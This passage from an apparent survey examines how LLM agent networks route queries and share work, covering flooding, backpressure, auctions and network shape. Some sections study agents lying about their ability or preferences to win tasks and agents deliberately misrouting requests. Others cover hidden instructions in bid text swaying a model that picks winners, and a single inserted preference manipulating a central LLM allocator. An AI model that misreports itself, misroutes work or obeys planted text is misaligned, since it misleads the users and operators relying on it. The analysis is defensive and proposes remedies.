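Lv and colleagues tested ways to search with less traffic. One is to flood a small area first and widen it only if that fails. Another is to send out several copies of a request, each of which moves to one random neighbour at a time. The second method found files almost as quickly as flooding and in many cases cut traffic by a factor of about 100. DecArena included neither method. They would probably help less there, because each tool has a single owner, whereas even a rare file in Lv and colleagues' simulations was on about one computer in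 800. In a real network, though, many abilities would also have several owners.

Success with flooding also ranged from 15.7% to 72.8%, even though the software forwarded the requests automatically, so the difference must come mainly from what the models did with the requests and results. Qwen3.5 0.8B scored 66.8% on collaboration with flooding. An agent that requested every tool, received every result and used none of them correctly would score 66.7%, so this model probably found many of the tools and then failed to combine their outputs. *Silo-Bench* (2026) reports the same pattern when the information for a task is spread across agents. The agents gathered nearly everything they needed but often couldn't produce the right answer from it, and on the hardest tasks success fell to 0% with 50 or more agents.

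### Training the models

Cheng and colleagues tried three kinds of training on Qwen3.5 models with 0.8, 2 and 4 billion parameters. Models trained to imitate high-scoring past runs completed 0.4% to 0.8% of tasks. Models trained with reinforcement learning, which rewarded correct and efficient runs, completed 0.2% to 0.5%. Models trained to copy the choices of a version of themselves that could see the route to every tool completed 3.3% to 5.7%.

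The untrained 0.8B model completed 1.5%, so the first two methods made it worse. Imitation did teach it to ask for help, raising its collaboration score from 14.9% to 49.5%. But training can't teach a model where the tools are in a network it has never encountered. The third method has a related weakness, because a choice can look arbitrary to a model that can't see the route behind it.

The researchers also removed flooding from the examples the models were trained to imitate because they considered it a bad habit, but it is the only strategy that works without knowing where tools are. They didn't test trained models with GraphHarness's notes, though that combination seems more promising.

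### When agents know the route

In two further versions of the test, agents were told the owner of each required tool, a shortest path from the entry agent to that owner, and the first neighbour on that path. In one version only the entry agent was told this, and in the other every agent that handled the task was.

| Model | Only the entry agent knows the route | Every agent knows the route |
|---|---|---|
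| Gemma 12B | 33.3% | 13.1% |
| Gemma 4 26B | 33.5% | 27.7% |
| Muse Glimmer 30B | 33.6% | 5.1% |

Cheng and colleagues describe these versions as upper bounds, but flooding did much better than either with all three models.

An entry agent that knows the route can choose the right first neighbour, but the next agent has to guess unless the message includes the route. The three models score within 0.3 points of one another, which suggests that something about the tasks limits their scores, possibly the share of runs in which every tool was at most one hop away.

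Giving every agent the route should have removed that limit. The most likely reason it didn't is that every agent received the path as written for the entry agent. In the example, the path to blue comet is A, E, F, G, and the instruction is to contact E first. When the request reaches F, that agent has to find itself in the list and choose G. If it follows the instruction to contact E, it sends the request backwards. A task that needs several tools comes with several paths, most of them irrelevant to the agent reading them.

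Agents may also have rejected requests after reading that another agent owned the tool. DecArena records how often agents reject requests for tools they don't own, but the paper doesn't give the figures, which would help test this. A simple experiment would be to rewrite the path from each agent's own position and see whether success recovers.

### Bad directions

GraphHarness depends on agents forwarding requests in good faith. In one experiment, some agents deliberately sent requests to the least promising neighbour.

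| Misrouting agents | Success | Efficiency |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 53.7% | 71.5% |
| 1 | 22.5% | 55.1% |
| 2 | 13.5% | 41.6% |
| 3 | 3.2% | 33.8% |

A single misrouting agent reduced the number of successes by 58%. That is a surprisingly large drop, because few routes in a large network pass through any one ordinary agent. The paper doesn't give the size of the network, which may have been small. The misrouting agents may also have been in central positions, where Cheng and colleagues found that they did the most damage.

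Bad directions might also have spread through the agents' notes. Grötschla and colleagues found that agents generally accept what their neighbours report about the network, including mistakes.

A second experiment arranged the agents in a ring, so that each had two neighbours, and gave each agent two sources of directions. Success was 53.7% when both sources were right and 27.2% when one was right and the other pointed the opposite way. The size of this drop is doubtful, because the 53.7% and the other two scores for the version without conflict are identical to those in the main test, which used different networks. Agents on a ring with two correct sources should also have found the task much easier than a score of 53.7% suggests.

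### The missing comparison with a registry

DecArena has no measured score for a global registry, a central list of every tool and its owner. The paper lists the result as "Out of Context", presumably because descriptions of more than 100,000 tools would not fit in a model's input. But each network contains only 372 tools, and each task gives the exact names of the tools it requires. An ordinary database could look up their owners without a language model, so a registry would probably have beaten every method in the paper.

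Privacy is still a reason to do without a central list of agents, and so is the difficulty of keeping a very large list up to date. But GraphHarness protects privacy only partly, because its agents advertise their abilities to neighbours, which can pass the information on.

A registry is harder to search when a request describes a need instead of naming a tool. In *SSR*, Maldonado Cárdenas, Astudillo and da Fonseca (2026) gave GPT-4o-mini, an old and small model, the descriptions of 1,000 artificial agents. It picked the right one for 97.6% of 250 requests, but had to read about 64,000 tokens each time. In a separate test that used web passages in place of agents, every call failed when the list had 5,000 entries (roughly 448,000 tokens). To solve this, they ran a keyword search first and showed the model at most 20 candidates. Accuracy was then between 88% and 90%, and each request used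 fewer than 1,700 tokens.

Real agents are harder to find than artificial ones, because their descriptions are a poor guide to what they can do. For *AgentSearchBench*, Wu, Mammadli and colleagues (2026) collected nearly 10,000 agents from public platforms and ran about 20 of them on each task to see which succeeded. With the best search method, only 37.5% of the top five results were known to be able to do the task. The true figure may be higher, because the researchers didn't test the remaining agents on that task. Rankings improved substantially when the search also used results from a few trial runs. DecArena leaves out this difficulty because each tool's name always matches what it does, so an agent only has to find the right tool.

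## How do agents share out the work when many queries arrive at once?

Sending each query to the best agent for it can overload one agent when many queries arrive together. Suppose three agents can each finish 10 queries a minute, and 15 new queries arrive every minute. If every agent hands its queries to the one with the highest success rate, that agent's queue grows by 5 a minute. After an hour, the queue holds 300 queries and a new one waits half an hour, while the other two agents have nothing to do.

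To spread the load, agents need some signal of how busy the others are, such as queue lengths or prices.

### Moving work towards shorter queues

Tassiulas and Ephremides published the standard queue-based method, *backpressure routing*, in 1990. They designed it for radio networks in which packets cross several links. Each node compares its own queue with its neighbours' queues and sends packets where the difference is largest, so work flows from longer queues to shorter ones. Nodes do this without a map of the network, a traffic forecast, or the learned delay estimates that made Q-routing slow to respond when congestion cleared.

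Agents can share out work by favouring handoffs from longer to shorter queues where the difference in length is greatest. The usual proof that this works measures congestion as the sum of the squared queue lengths. Moving one task from a queue of 10 to a queue of 4 lowers the total from 100 + 16 = 116 to 81 + 25 = 106. Moving it to a queue of 9 instead changes nothing, because the two queues swap lengths. The total falls more when the difference in length is larger. Under standard assumptions, always favouring the largest differences keeps the queues from growing without limit whenever any routing rule could.

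A packet leaves a data network only at its destination, but any agent can answer a query, well or badly. Plain backpressure would therefore send a hard mathematics question to a weak agent simply because that agent was idle.

### Adding skill to the score

*DEALS* describes a version of backpressure that also accounts for how good each agent is at the task. Each agent keeps a separate queue for each type of task, such as coding or mathematics. Its backlog for each type includes the tasks it is working on as well as those waiting, because answering a query takes much longer than transmitting a packet.

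Each agent also keeps a success rate for each type, calculated as

(successes + 1) / (successes + failures + 2).

An agent with eight successes and two failures has a rate of 9/12, or 0.75, and an untried agent has a rate of 0.5. The agents collect these results in a warm-up on practice tasks with known answers. If several agents worked on parts of one task, the final answer counts as a success or failure for all of them. The rates stay fixed during the test.

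When agent i has a task to place, it gives each neighbour j the score

backlog of i − backlog of j + V × (success rate of j − success rate of i).

The weight V sets how many queued tasks an advantage in skill can offset. Suppose V is 80, agent i succeeds on 50% of its mathematics tasks, and its neighbour j succeeds on 70%. Agent j's advantage then equals 80 × 0.2 = 16 queued tasks. If i has 4 tasks queued and j has 10, the score is 4 − 10 + 16 = 10, and the task goes to j despite its longer queue. When V is 0, the score depends only on queue lengths.

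An agent forwards a task only if the best score exceeds a margin, which the researchers set at 1. For two equally skilled agents with backlogs of 5 and 4, the score is exactly 1, so the task stays where it is. Without a margin, the agent would forward it, the backlogs would become 4 and 5, and the next task might come straight back. In the example with V = 80, agent i keeps sending tasks to j until j's backlog is 15 longer than i's.

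Two further rules limit how often a task is passed on. An agent can't return a task to the agent that just sent it, and after three hops the agent holding it must work on the task.

Choosing an agent this way takes only simple arithmetic and requires no model call. However, an agent in DEALS treats all problems of the same type alike, whereas a self-judging agent can keep the easy ones and hand on the hard ones.

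Separate queues can also hide how busy an agent is. An agent with 30 coding tasks and no algebra problems looks idle to a neighbour trying to hand on an algebra problem. Since each agent takes its next task from its longest queue, the algebra problem could wait behind nearly all the coding tasks.

### How much work did the agents share?

The main test used one agent from each of the Qwen, Mistral and Llama families, each with 7 or 8 billion parameters. MMLU-Pro is a set of multiple-choice questions on academic subjects.

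| Test set | Accuracy at V = 0 | Accuracy at V = 20 | Accuracy at V = 80 | Final answers by Qwen, Mistral and Llama at V = 80 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MATH | 44.29% | 60.71% | 73.57% | 138, 0, 2 |
| BBH | 56% | 66% | 73% | 88, 0, 12 |
| MMLU-Pro | 43% | 47% | 53% | 64, 5, 31 |

The three agents each produced about a third of the final answers at V = 0, but at V = 80 Qwen produced about 99% of those on MATH. The 29-point rise on that benchmark therefore came from almost abandoning load sharing, which looks much like the pile-up that backpressure should prevent. A pool of three Qwen agents scored 72.86% at the same setting, solving one problem fewer out of 140 than the mixed pool.

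The size of the test helps explain why. The 140 problems covered seven types of mathematics, so each type had about 20. With V = 80, a lead of 0.25 in success rate outweighs 20 queued tasks. If each type had its own queue, backlog could rarely outweigh a clear difference in skill. Backlog would matter more in a busy service with hundreds of waiting tasks, and its operator would have to choose V again.

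MMLU-Pro gives better evidence of useful sharing. Qwen gave 64% of the answers there and the other two models gave the rest, yet the mixed pool scored 53%, about the same as three Qwen agents (52%). With only 100 questions, though, a difference of several points could easily be chance.

Adding weak agents to a pool lowered its score on MATH. A pool of three Qwen agents, one Mistral and one Llama scored 72.86% at V = 80 and 47.86% at V = 0. With two more Llama agents, it scored 67.86% at V = 80 and 40.00% at V = 0.

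DEALS completed between 4.7 and 22.7 times as many tasks per minute as AgentNet, but AgentNet processes one task at a time, while three DEALS agents with nine slots each can work on 27 at once. Parallel work alone could account for the whole gain, whatever the routing rule. A fair test would give the same 27 slots to a simpler rule, such as random assignment. There is also no comparison of throughput at different values of V, so we can't tell how much the higher accuracy reduced speed.

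All the tests used three, five or seven agents, each connected to all the others. Each agent could therefore compare itself with the whole pool, and a central load balancer with the same numbers could have applied the same rule. The claim that local information is enough needs testing in a sparse network, where a skilled agent may be several hops away. The score would work poorly there, because it includes a neighbour's own success rate but not those of the agents beyond it.

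### Work that an agent has already done

Two equally skilled agents with equal queues may need different amounts of time to answer the same query. For example, an agent that has recently read a long contract can reuse the stored computation to answer another question about it. *Augmented Backpressure for Decentralized Management of Agentic Networks* (Zhang, Tang and Lan, 2026) extends backpressure to account for this stored context, which also includes retrieved documents and checked tool results.

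Their rule gives each possible action a *pressure*:

tasks waiting for this action − expected queue at the next stage − ν × penalty.

The penalty covers cost and loss of quality, and ν sets its weight, much as V does for skill in DEALS. Suppose 10 queries are waiting for an agent and 8 answers are waiting for a checker. If every answer needs checking and we ignore the penalty, answering a query has a pressure of 10 − 8 = 2. If the agent has verified results in memory, so that only a fifth of its answers need checking, the pressure is 10 − 0.2 × 8 = 8.4. Under the rule, this agent then takes priority over one with the same queue and nothing useful in memory.

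Stored results can increase how much work the network can handle. Suppose an agent can answer 2 queries a minute and a checker can check only 1. If every answer needs checking, the pair can handle at most 1 query a minute. If stored results mean that only half the answers need checking, the limit rises to 2. Memory is finite, so agents must also choose what to keep, and Zhang and colleagues include that choice in the same calculation.

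In the simulation, plain backpressure kept queues under control up to a load of 0.6, on a scale where the best comparison rule reached 1.0. The memory-aware rule reached 0.9, and joining the shortest queue reached 0.5.

They also measured the trade-off that the DEALS tests leave out. Raising ν from 0 to 20 lowered the average penalty by 7%, from 3.24 to 3.02, but lengthened the average backlog by 60%, from 209 to 336. This matches their theory, which predicts that as ν grows, the penalty approaches its minimum by ever smaller steps, while the bound on the backlog rises in proportion to ν.

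These experiments did not run any language models. The proof of stability applies to a planner that looks several steps ahead, but the simulation used a simpler rule that looks one step ahead, so the guarantee doesn't automatically apply to it. As printed, that rule chooses actions for all the agents in one joint calculation, so the network would need a central solver or a way to split the calculation among the agents.

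### Prices for agents with different owners

Backpressure works only if agents report their queues accurately and accept whatever work arrives. Agents that belong to different companies may do neither. Each owner knows what its agent costs to run and may have reasons to keep that private, but a market gives owners a reason to reveal it.

Suppose two equally able agents can answer a query, A at a cost of 2 cents and B at a cost of 4. In a *second-price* auction, the lowest bidder wins and receives the second-lowest bid, so neither agent gains by misstating its cost. If both bid their true costs, A wins and receives 4 cents, for a profit of 2. Any other bid below 4 would bring A the same payment, and a bid above 4 would lose it the job. B could take the job from A by bidding 1 cent, but it would then receive 2 cents for work that costs it 4.

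In a *first-price* auction, the winner receives its own bid, so A would do better to bid just under 4 cents. But A would have to guess B's cost, and might guess wrong.

The *Vickrey–Clarke–Groves* (VCG) rule extends the second-price idea to more complicated allocations. It pays each winner its bid plus the amount by which its participation improved the total outcome. In the example, A's participation cuts the cost of the answer from 4 cents to 2, so A receives its 2-cent bid plus the 2 cents saved, or 4 cents in total.

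*Markets Not Planners* (Liu, Li and colleagues, 2026) uses a VCG-style payment in AgentLance, a market for language-model agents. Agents base their bids for tasks on their private costs and on strategy notes they write for themselves. An allocator picks the winners using the bids and public records of each agent's reputation. An agent that wins a complex task can divide it and subcontract the parts through the same market.

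AgentLance consistently did better than single models, central orchestration and simpler markets on mathematics, programming, knowledge questions and tasks that require tools. As the weight on cost rose, cheaper agents did more of the work. Central allocation by a language model was easy to manipulate, since inserting a single preference nearly doubled one agent's share of the tasks.

The agents were imperfect traders, however. Some misjudged their own costs or bid poorly, and results improved further when the experimenters corrected these errors.

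The Strange Loop Canon blog post *Why Coase needs Hayek* reports a similar result from a smaller experiment. Having a frontier model manage other models cost four times as much as letting them compete for the work, and produced worse results.

Neither finding contradicts the theorem by Ao and colleagues, because a planner that knew every agent's true cost and ability could do as well as any market. The case for a market is that a real planner has no good way to get this information from agents with other owners. AgentLance is also only partly decentralised, because it leaves costs and bidding to the agents but still uses an allocator to decide who gets each task.

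### Prices as a signal from further along

Prices can also give agents an estimate of how much the rest of the network can add, which DiSRouter's agents lacked. *Decentralized LLM Workflows via Sequential Auctions* (2026) builds on a 2020 proposal by Chang and colleagues to assign the steps of a task to agents through a series of auctions.

Suppose agent A pays 3 cents for the right to work on a query, spends 1 cent on the first step and sells the unfinished work to agent B for 6 cents, making a profit of 2 cents. B's bid depends on its expected earnings from finishing the work or selling it on, so the bid serves as an estimate of Vᵢ₊₁, the value of the line from the next agent onwards. Low bids from every agent indicate that the others also estimate a low chance of solving the query, so A should not spend more on it.

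Chang and colleagues used second-price auctions, which required an artificial copy of each agent to keep payments consistent from one step to the next. The 2026 paper finds that first-price auctions can work without the copies. The method still needs enough bidders to compete for each step and a central assessor to judge the final result.

### What stops an agent from overstating its ability?

In DEALS, each agent reports its own success rate to its neighbours. At V = 80, an agent that claimed a rate of 0.9 when its true rate was 0.5 would gain as much priority as if its queue were 32 tasks shorter. Since success rates stay fixed after the warm-up, later failures wouldn't lower the claimed rate. An agent whose owner wanted to avoid work could report a low rate or a long queue.

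A second-price auction gives agents no reason to lie about their costs, but they still have a reason to lie about their ability. Suppose a correct answer is worth 10 cents to the user. Agent A has a 90% chance of being right and costs 4 cents, so its net value is 9 − 4 = 5 cents. Agent B has a 60% chance and costs 2 cents, so its net value is 6 − 2 = 4 cents. The auction selects the agent with the highest claimed net value and pays it an amount that leaves the user with the runner-up's claimed net value. If both agents are honest, A wins and receives 5 cents, which is the 9 cents its answer is worth on average minus B's net value of 4 cents.

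If B falsely claims a 95% chance, its claimed value is 9.5 − 2 = 7.5 cents, so it wins and receives 9.5 − 5 = 4.5 cents, whether or not its answer is right. After subtracting its cost of 2 cents, B makes 2.5 cents by lying.

Paying by results removes the profit from lying. The winner now receives 10 cents for a correct answer and nothing for a wrong one, and pays a fee equal to the runner-up's value. If A wins honestly, its expected payment is 9 cents. After a fee of 4 cents and a cost of 4 cents, it makes 1 cent, the same profit as before. If B wins by lying, its expected payment is 6 cents. After a fee of 5 cents and a cost of 2 cents, it loses 1 cent.

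| Case | Winner | Winner's expected profit | User's expected gain |
|---|---|---|---|
| Both honest, either payment rule | A | 1 cent | 4 cents |
| B claims 95%, fixed payment | B | 2.5 cents | 1.5 cents |
| B claims 95%, payment by results | B | −1 cent | 5 cents |

This remedy needs someone who can tell whether the answer is right, and agents that can bear a loss. In *Economy of Minds*, agents bid for the right to act and earn money from the rewards that follow. Those that keep overbidding go bankrupt, and new agents replace them.

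A program with tests is easy to check, but legal advice is much harder. In *LLM-Agent Interactions on Markets with Information Asymmetries*, Erlei and Meub (2026) simulated markets in which GPT-5.1 agents sold services whose quality the buyer couldn't judge. Markets with one-off transactions broke down unless the rules made sellers liable for poor service. Reputation had mixed effects, as did the ability to verify what the seller had provided.

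Language models seem to respond well when designers can write rules that reward honesty. *Do Matching Mechanisms Work with LLM Agents?* (2026) tested rules for pairing up participants in a market. Agents misreported their preferences when doing so helped them. Rules that always make honesty the best strategy worked even better on agents than on people, who sometimes misunderstand such rules and lie to their own disadvantage. But *SoK* (2026), a survey of economic systems for agents, concludes that current agent markets offer weaker guarantees than classical auction theory. Even the classical results it reviews cover only manipulation by one participant, possibly under several names, not collusion.

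A second danger is that a bid can include persuasive text along with its price, and this text can sway a language model that is choosing the winner. *SoK* notes that in one shopping prototype, instructions hidden in text changed how the model ranked the options.

### Do claims of quality help at all?

*LDP* (Prakash, 2026) tested a protocol in which each agent has an identity card. The card lists the agent's model family, cost, speed and a "quality hint" between 0 and 1. Three small models had hints of 0.85, 0.80 and 0.55. A router used the cards to assign 30 tasks, and another language model graded the answers from 1 to 10.

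| How the router chose an agent | Average grade | Average time |
|---|---|---|
| Identity cards with quality hints | 6.80 | 85.6 seconds |
| Names of skills only | 7.43 | 67.4 seconds |
| At random | 6.95 | 42.2 seconds |

The differences in grade are not statistically significant, so the hints did not measurably improve quality. Easy tasks ran about 12 times as fast because the hints sent them to a small model, but the average task took longer. With only three agents, random choice picks the best one a third of the time, so a larger pool might show more benefit. Prakash also set the hints in advance, so no agent had the chance to exaggerate.

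A second experiment, closer to the problem of false claims, had the system combine answers from three agents on 15 tasks. Each answer could carry a record of the agent's confidence and of any checks. When these records were noisy, the combined answers were worse than with no records. Relying on unverified confidence can therefore make answers worse even without deliberate deception.

An auction makes agents' honest mistakes about their own ability worse, because it tends to select the agent that overestimates itself most. Suppose ten agents each have a 60% chance of answering correctly, and each estimates its chance at either 50% or 70%, with equal probability. The estimates are right on average, but in 99.9% of auctions at least one agent will estimate 70%, and if costs are equal, one of the agents that did so will win. Winning is therefore a sign of overconfidence, which makes the calibration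 problem harder. *MarketBench* (2026) accordingly treats the ability to predict one's own costs and chances of success as a precondition for markets among agents.

The simplest way to correct for agents' inflated claims is to rely on their track records instead. *The Hitchhiker's Guide to Agentic AI* (2026), a textbook, recommends that bids include an agent's past success rate on similar tasks, since language models often overestimate what they can do. In the simulated job market of *When AI Agents Compete for Jobs* (2025), clients weigh an agent's price against its reputation for the relevant skill, which is scored from recent paid work. The penalties for failure in expert referral networks are also meant to correct for inflated claims.

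A track record takes time to build, so a capable new agent may struggle to win its first tasks. An owner whose agent has a bad record might also re-register it under a new name.

*COALESCE* (2025) proposes skill certificates that other agents can verify without seeing the owner's proprietary information. Cryptography can show that nobody has altered a certificate, but its reliability also depends on how well the test measured the skill, and the provider may have changed the model since the test.

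In *Scaling Small Agents Through Strategy Auctions* (2026), agents bid by writing a short plan for solving the task. A jury of all the agents, including the plan's author, scores each plan. The system estimates the cost from the agent's price and the length of its plan, then picks the agent with the lowest cost minus value. To win, a weak agent would have to write a convincing plan, which is harder than claiming a high number, but a good plan doesn't guarantee that its author can carry it out. The jury also adds work that grows quickly with the number of agents. If each juror scores each plan separately, 5 agents need 25 scores per task, and 50 agents need 2,500.

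## How much does the shape of the network matter?

The experiments with DEALS connected every agent to every other, and most auctions also let any agent bid. In a large network, each agent would probably be linked to only a small share of the others. The network's shape then affects how many hops a query needs, how many options an agent has at each hop, how much of the network one failure cuts off and where work piles up.

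### Thirty-one agents in three arrangements

Suppose a network has 31 agents and only one, equally likely to be any of them, can answer a given query. In a line, the query passes through the agents in order until it reaches the right one. In a binary tree, each agent above the bottom row can hand the query to either of two agents below it, so the five rows hold 1, 2, 4, 8 and 16 agents. In a full mesh, the entry agent can hand the query directly to any of the other 30.

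| | Line | Binary tree | Full mesh |
|---|---|---|---|
| Most hops a query can need | 30 | 4 | 1 |
| Average number of hops | 15 | 3.2 | 1.0 |
| Agents to choose from at each hop | 1 | 2 | 30 |
| Other agents cut off by one failure, at worst | 29 | 14 | 0 |
| Other agents cut off by one failure, on average | 14.5 | 2.3 | 0 |

The last two rows leave out the entry agent, whose failure stops the whole network unless queries can enter through another agent. A second entry point is easy to arrange in a mesh, where any agent can reach all the others, but an agent partway down a line or tree can reach only those below it.

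The network's shape also affects how many queries each agent handles. If 31 queries arrive, one for each agent, the entry agent handles all 31 in every arrangement. The second agent in the line handles 30, each agent in the tree's second row handles 15, and each of the other agents in the mesh handles one. In total, the line needs 465 handovers, the tree 98 and the mesh 30.

These handovers take little time if agents refuse in a few words. If each took 3% as long as an answer, which is within the range Zheng and colleagues measured, the line's handovers would together take as long as 14 answers and the tree's as long as three. The mesh needs the fewest handovers, but each may take longer because the entry agent has to compare 30 candidates instead of just saying "I don't know".

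Shape matters much less in a small network. A query makes at most four hops along DiSRouter's line of five agents, the same maximum as in the tree of 31 agents.

### Wrong turns

A tree replaces one choice among 30 agents with up to four choices between two branches. If each agent picks the right branch 90% of the time, and the errors are independent, a query that needs four hops reaches the right agent with probability 0.9⁴, or about 66%. Raising that to 90% would require each agent to be right 97.4% of the time.

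The entry agent in a full mesh could match the tree by picking the right agent out of 30 in 66% of cases. Whether this is easier than choosing the right branches in a tree depends on what the agents know. The mesh's entry agent needs accurate descriptions of all 30 agents, while an agent in the tree needs a good summary of everything in each branch.

A line has no branches, but an agent can still answer a query that it should have handed on. If each agent makes the right decision 90% of the time, only 4% of the queries meant for the last of 31 agents will reach it.

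Assuming that agents make errors independently is probably too pessimistic. If every agent errs on the same confusing queries, the errors fall on fewer queries, and more of the others pass through the network without one.

Early mistakes in a tree also do more damage than late ones. A wrong choice at the first hop sends the query into a branch of 15 agents, none of which can answer it, while a wrong choice at the last hop wastes only one visit if the agent there can send the query back. Agents could correct either mistake if allowed to return queries to the agent above, but one of them must first recognise that its branch can't answer.

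### Short paths that agents can't find

A sparse mesh can have short paths between all its agents that the agents have no way to find. Kleinberg proved this for a simple family of networks in *The Small-World Phenomenon* (2000). The work was prompted by the psychologist Stanley Milgram's experiments in the 1960s, in which people tried to get a letter to a stranger by passing it through acquaintances. Some letters arrived in only a few steps, so short chains existed and people could find them without a map of the whole network.

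Kleinberg's model places people, or agents, on an n × n grid. Each agent has links to its nearest neighbours and one long-range link to a random agent. The chance that this link leads to a particular agent at distance d is proportional to 1/dʳ, so a higher r makes long links rarer. An agent holding a message knows the layout of the grid, the target's position, its own links and the links of the agents that held the message before it. It must pass the message to one of its contacts.

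The theorem gives the average number of steps needed to reach the target, up to constant factors:

- If r = 2, agents can deliver the message in at most about (log n)² steps.
- If r is below 2, every method that uses only this local information needs at least about n^((2 − r)/3) steps.
- If r is above 2, every such method needs at least about n^((r − 2)/(r − 1)) steps.

When r = 0, long-range links are equally likely to lead anywhere, and the shortest paths are only about log n steps long. Agents still need at least about n^(2/3) steps to deliver a message, because the links do too little to help them get closer to the target.

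At r = 2, the method that works is for each agent to pass the message to whichever contact is closest to the target. Clauset (2013), in *Network Analysis and Modeling*, notes that Milgram gave participants the same procedure. The method works because the long-range links cover all distances evenly. The number of agents between distance d and 2d grows as d², while the chance of a link to each one falls as 1/d², so the two effects cancel. There are about log n of these distance bands, so an agent has roughly a 1 in log n chance of a link that halves the remaining distance. The message needs about log n halvings, each taking about log n steps, for a total of about (log n)² steps.

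Even in this network, agents can't find the shortest paths. Giakkoupis and Schabanel (2011) note in *Optimal Path Search in Small Worlds* that the shortest path between the two most distant nodes grows with log n, while no local method can improve on (log n)² by more than a constant factor.

The theorem describes how search times grow with the size of the network, so it is of little use for predicting them in a particular small network. With a million rows, and ignoring the constants, the formulas give about 400 steps at r = 2 and 10,000 at r = 0. With 32 rows, or roughly 1,000 agents, they give 25 and 10, so which is faster depends on the constants. The best value of r is also less sharply defined in practice. In a simulation with 400 million nodes, shown in lecture slides from the University of Toronto, delivery was fastest near r = 2 but took about the same time anywhere between 1.5 and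 2.

The most important condition for query routing is that every agent knows where the target is and which contacts are closer to it. A query's subject could serve as its address if agents were organised into groups within groups, such as tax law within law. Slides from the University of Ioannina give a version of the theorem for this case, in which local search is fast only if the chance of a link between two agents is proportional to 1/bʰ. Here b is the number of smaller groups that each group splits into, and h is the number of levels up to the smallest group that both agents share. Each agent then has links at every level, from close colleagues to agents in distant fields.

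### Clues in DecArena's networks

DecArena shows how short the paths can be in a network that agents find very hard to search. Cheng and colleagues give these figures for their networks of 1,000 agents, which have about six neighbours per agent on average:

| Links between agents | Average shortest path | Longest shortest path | Most neighbours of any agent | Most tools owned by any agent |
|---|---|---|---|---|
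| Random | 4.06 | 9 | 14 | 4 |
| Concentrated on hubs | 3.43 | 6 | 95 | 9 |
| Mostly within specialities | 4.14 | 8 | 14 | 3 |

Paths lengthen slowly as agents are added. In the random networks, the average path rises from 1.31 hops with 10 agents to 4.06 with 1,000. Yet agents that had to pick a neighbour without notes or directions completed at most 7.8% of tasks, averaged over all the networks, so path length can't be the main obstacle.

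In the hub network, unlike the random one, the links give a clue about where a tool is, because an agent's chance of owning each tool is proportional to its number of links. The agent with 95 neighbours should own about six of the 372 tools, or 16 times the average, so it makes sense to send requests towards hubs. But agents see only their neighbours' identities, so they first have to learn which ones are hubs. Going through a hub shortens the path, but a hub that doesn't own the tool has a much harder choice, among up to 95 neighbours, and it also receives more of the traffic.

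In the third kind of network, each agent has one of eight specialities. Knowing the right speciality narrows the search from 1,000 agents to about 125, although some tools belong to agents outside that speciality. The construction rules imply that about 60% of links join agents with the same speciality. An agent with six neighbours therefore has two or three with other specialities. There are seven other specialities, so the agent usually has no direct link to the one it needs.

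This network also lacks the graded distances in Kleinberg's theorem. An agent either has the right speciality or it doesn't, so a request can't get gradually closer to the right agent. If specialities formed a hierarchy, a biology agent could send a chemistry request to a neighbour in physics, which probably has more links to chemistry agents. Cheng and colleagues' tools are grouped into subjects and narrower fields within them, but the links between agents depend only on the eight broad categories.

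Whether these clues helped remains unknown, because Cheng and colleagues combine the success rates for all three shapes.

### A tree that agents build as they work

*LLMs as Firmware Experts* (Zhang, Chen and colleagues, 2025) describes FirmHive, a system whose agents create the tree themselves. FirmHive looks for security flaws in firmware, the built-in software of devices such as routers and cameras. One firmware image can contain thousands of files, and a flaw may involve several of them.

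A single agent starts with the whole image and the user's request. Any agent can split its task, create sub-agents for the parts and wait for their results. Each sub-agent receives one object to examine and a goal, and starts with an empty context so that earlier work doesn't distract it. There are three types of agent:

- Directory agents list a folder's contents and create agents for the subfolders and files that look relevant.
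- File agents examine one file, and create function agents if it is a compiled program.
- Function agents trace how outside input moves through the program, creating another agent when the input passes into a new function.

An agent can communicate only with the agent that created it and the agents it creates. A shared store partly makes up for this isolation, because file agents record their findings there and search it for related ones. This lets them connect evidence from different branches.

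The main test used DeepSeek-V3.1 for every system. In the orchestrator design, one central agent created subtasks, and its workers could not divide them further. The fixed pipeline started an agent for every file. The table gives the average per firmware image for the simplest and hardest of five tasks.

| System | Findings: passwords and other secrets | Tokens | Findings: complete attack paths | Tokens |
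|---|---|---|---|---|
| Single agent | 4.2 | 0.12 million | 1.1 | 0.21 million |
| Fixed pipeline | 4.6 | 1.06 million | 1.4 | 2.36 million |
| Orchestrator | 4.0 | 0.65 million | 2.1 | 2.06 million |
| FirmHive | 10.3 | 2.00 million | 36.8 | 17.43 million |

On attack paths, FirmHive reported 17 times as many findings as the orchestrator and used 8 times as many tokens. Zhang and colleagues checked a sample of findings from all five tasks by hand, and 82% of FirmHive's were correct, compared with 42% of the orchestrator's and 25% of the single agent's. So the extra findings weren't just false alarms. But nobody tested the orchestrator with 17 million tokens, so part of the gap may come from how long each system kept working. When finding passwords, the single agent used far fewer tokens per finding.

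FirmHive's total overstates its lead over conventional security tools. FirmHive reported 1,802 vulnerabilities, and the best existing tool, Mango, reported 1,109. A manual check confirmed 71% of a sample of FirmHive's reports, which implies that about 1,280 of the 1,802 are real. For the two types of flaw that Mango looks for, FirmHive reported 1,206, only 9% more than Mango.

An ablation on ten images gives better evidence that letting every agent delegate made a difference. With the same limits on each agent, the orchestrator design used about 150 agents and found 3.3 attack paths per image, while FirmHive used about 190 and found 36.8. The number of agents therefore explains little of the gap. FirmHive's findings were also more repeatable, with an overlap between runs of 0.78, compared with 0.16 for the orchestrator (1 would mean identical findings). The ablation still did not equalise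 total tokens.

A second ablation tested the shared store. Having agents actively search it for connections helped most with flaws that involve several files, and less with flaws within a single file. This points to a general problem with trees, where agents in separate branches can't combine what they know. FirmHive solves it by adding a central component.

Its agents also don't have to pick a single branch. They read a folder's contents before delegating and can send agents into many branches at once, so a badly chosen branch wastes tokens but doesn't lose the query. In a typical run of some tasks, one agent had up to 79 sub-agents. Zhang and colleagues set a depth limit of four levels but report trees of nine or ten, perhaps because the limit applies separately to folders and functions.

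FirmHive's results don't transfer directly to self-routing, because an agent that delegates keeps responsibility for the task and combines the results, whereas an agent that hands on a query gives up responsibility for it.

### Five structures with the same routers

In August 2026, Feng and colleagues compared several structures on the same mix of general knowledge, mathematics and programming questions. A central router picked the model for each position, and the structure fixed when each model worked, so no model decided whether to hand a query on. The last column averages the scores of seven learned routers.

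| Structure | How it works | Model calls per query | Largest model in every position | Average with learned routers |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Star | A planner splits the task among three agents and combines their work | 6 | 69.0 | 74.5 |
| Tree | A planner works through two sub-planners, each with one agent | 7 | 67.0 | 75.4 |
| Graph | Three agents answer separately, then revise after seeing each other's work | 7 | 77.2 | 76.5 |
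| Chain | Agents check and improve the previous answer in turn | 4 | 69.0 | 75.5 |
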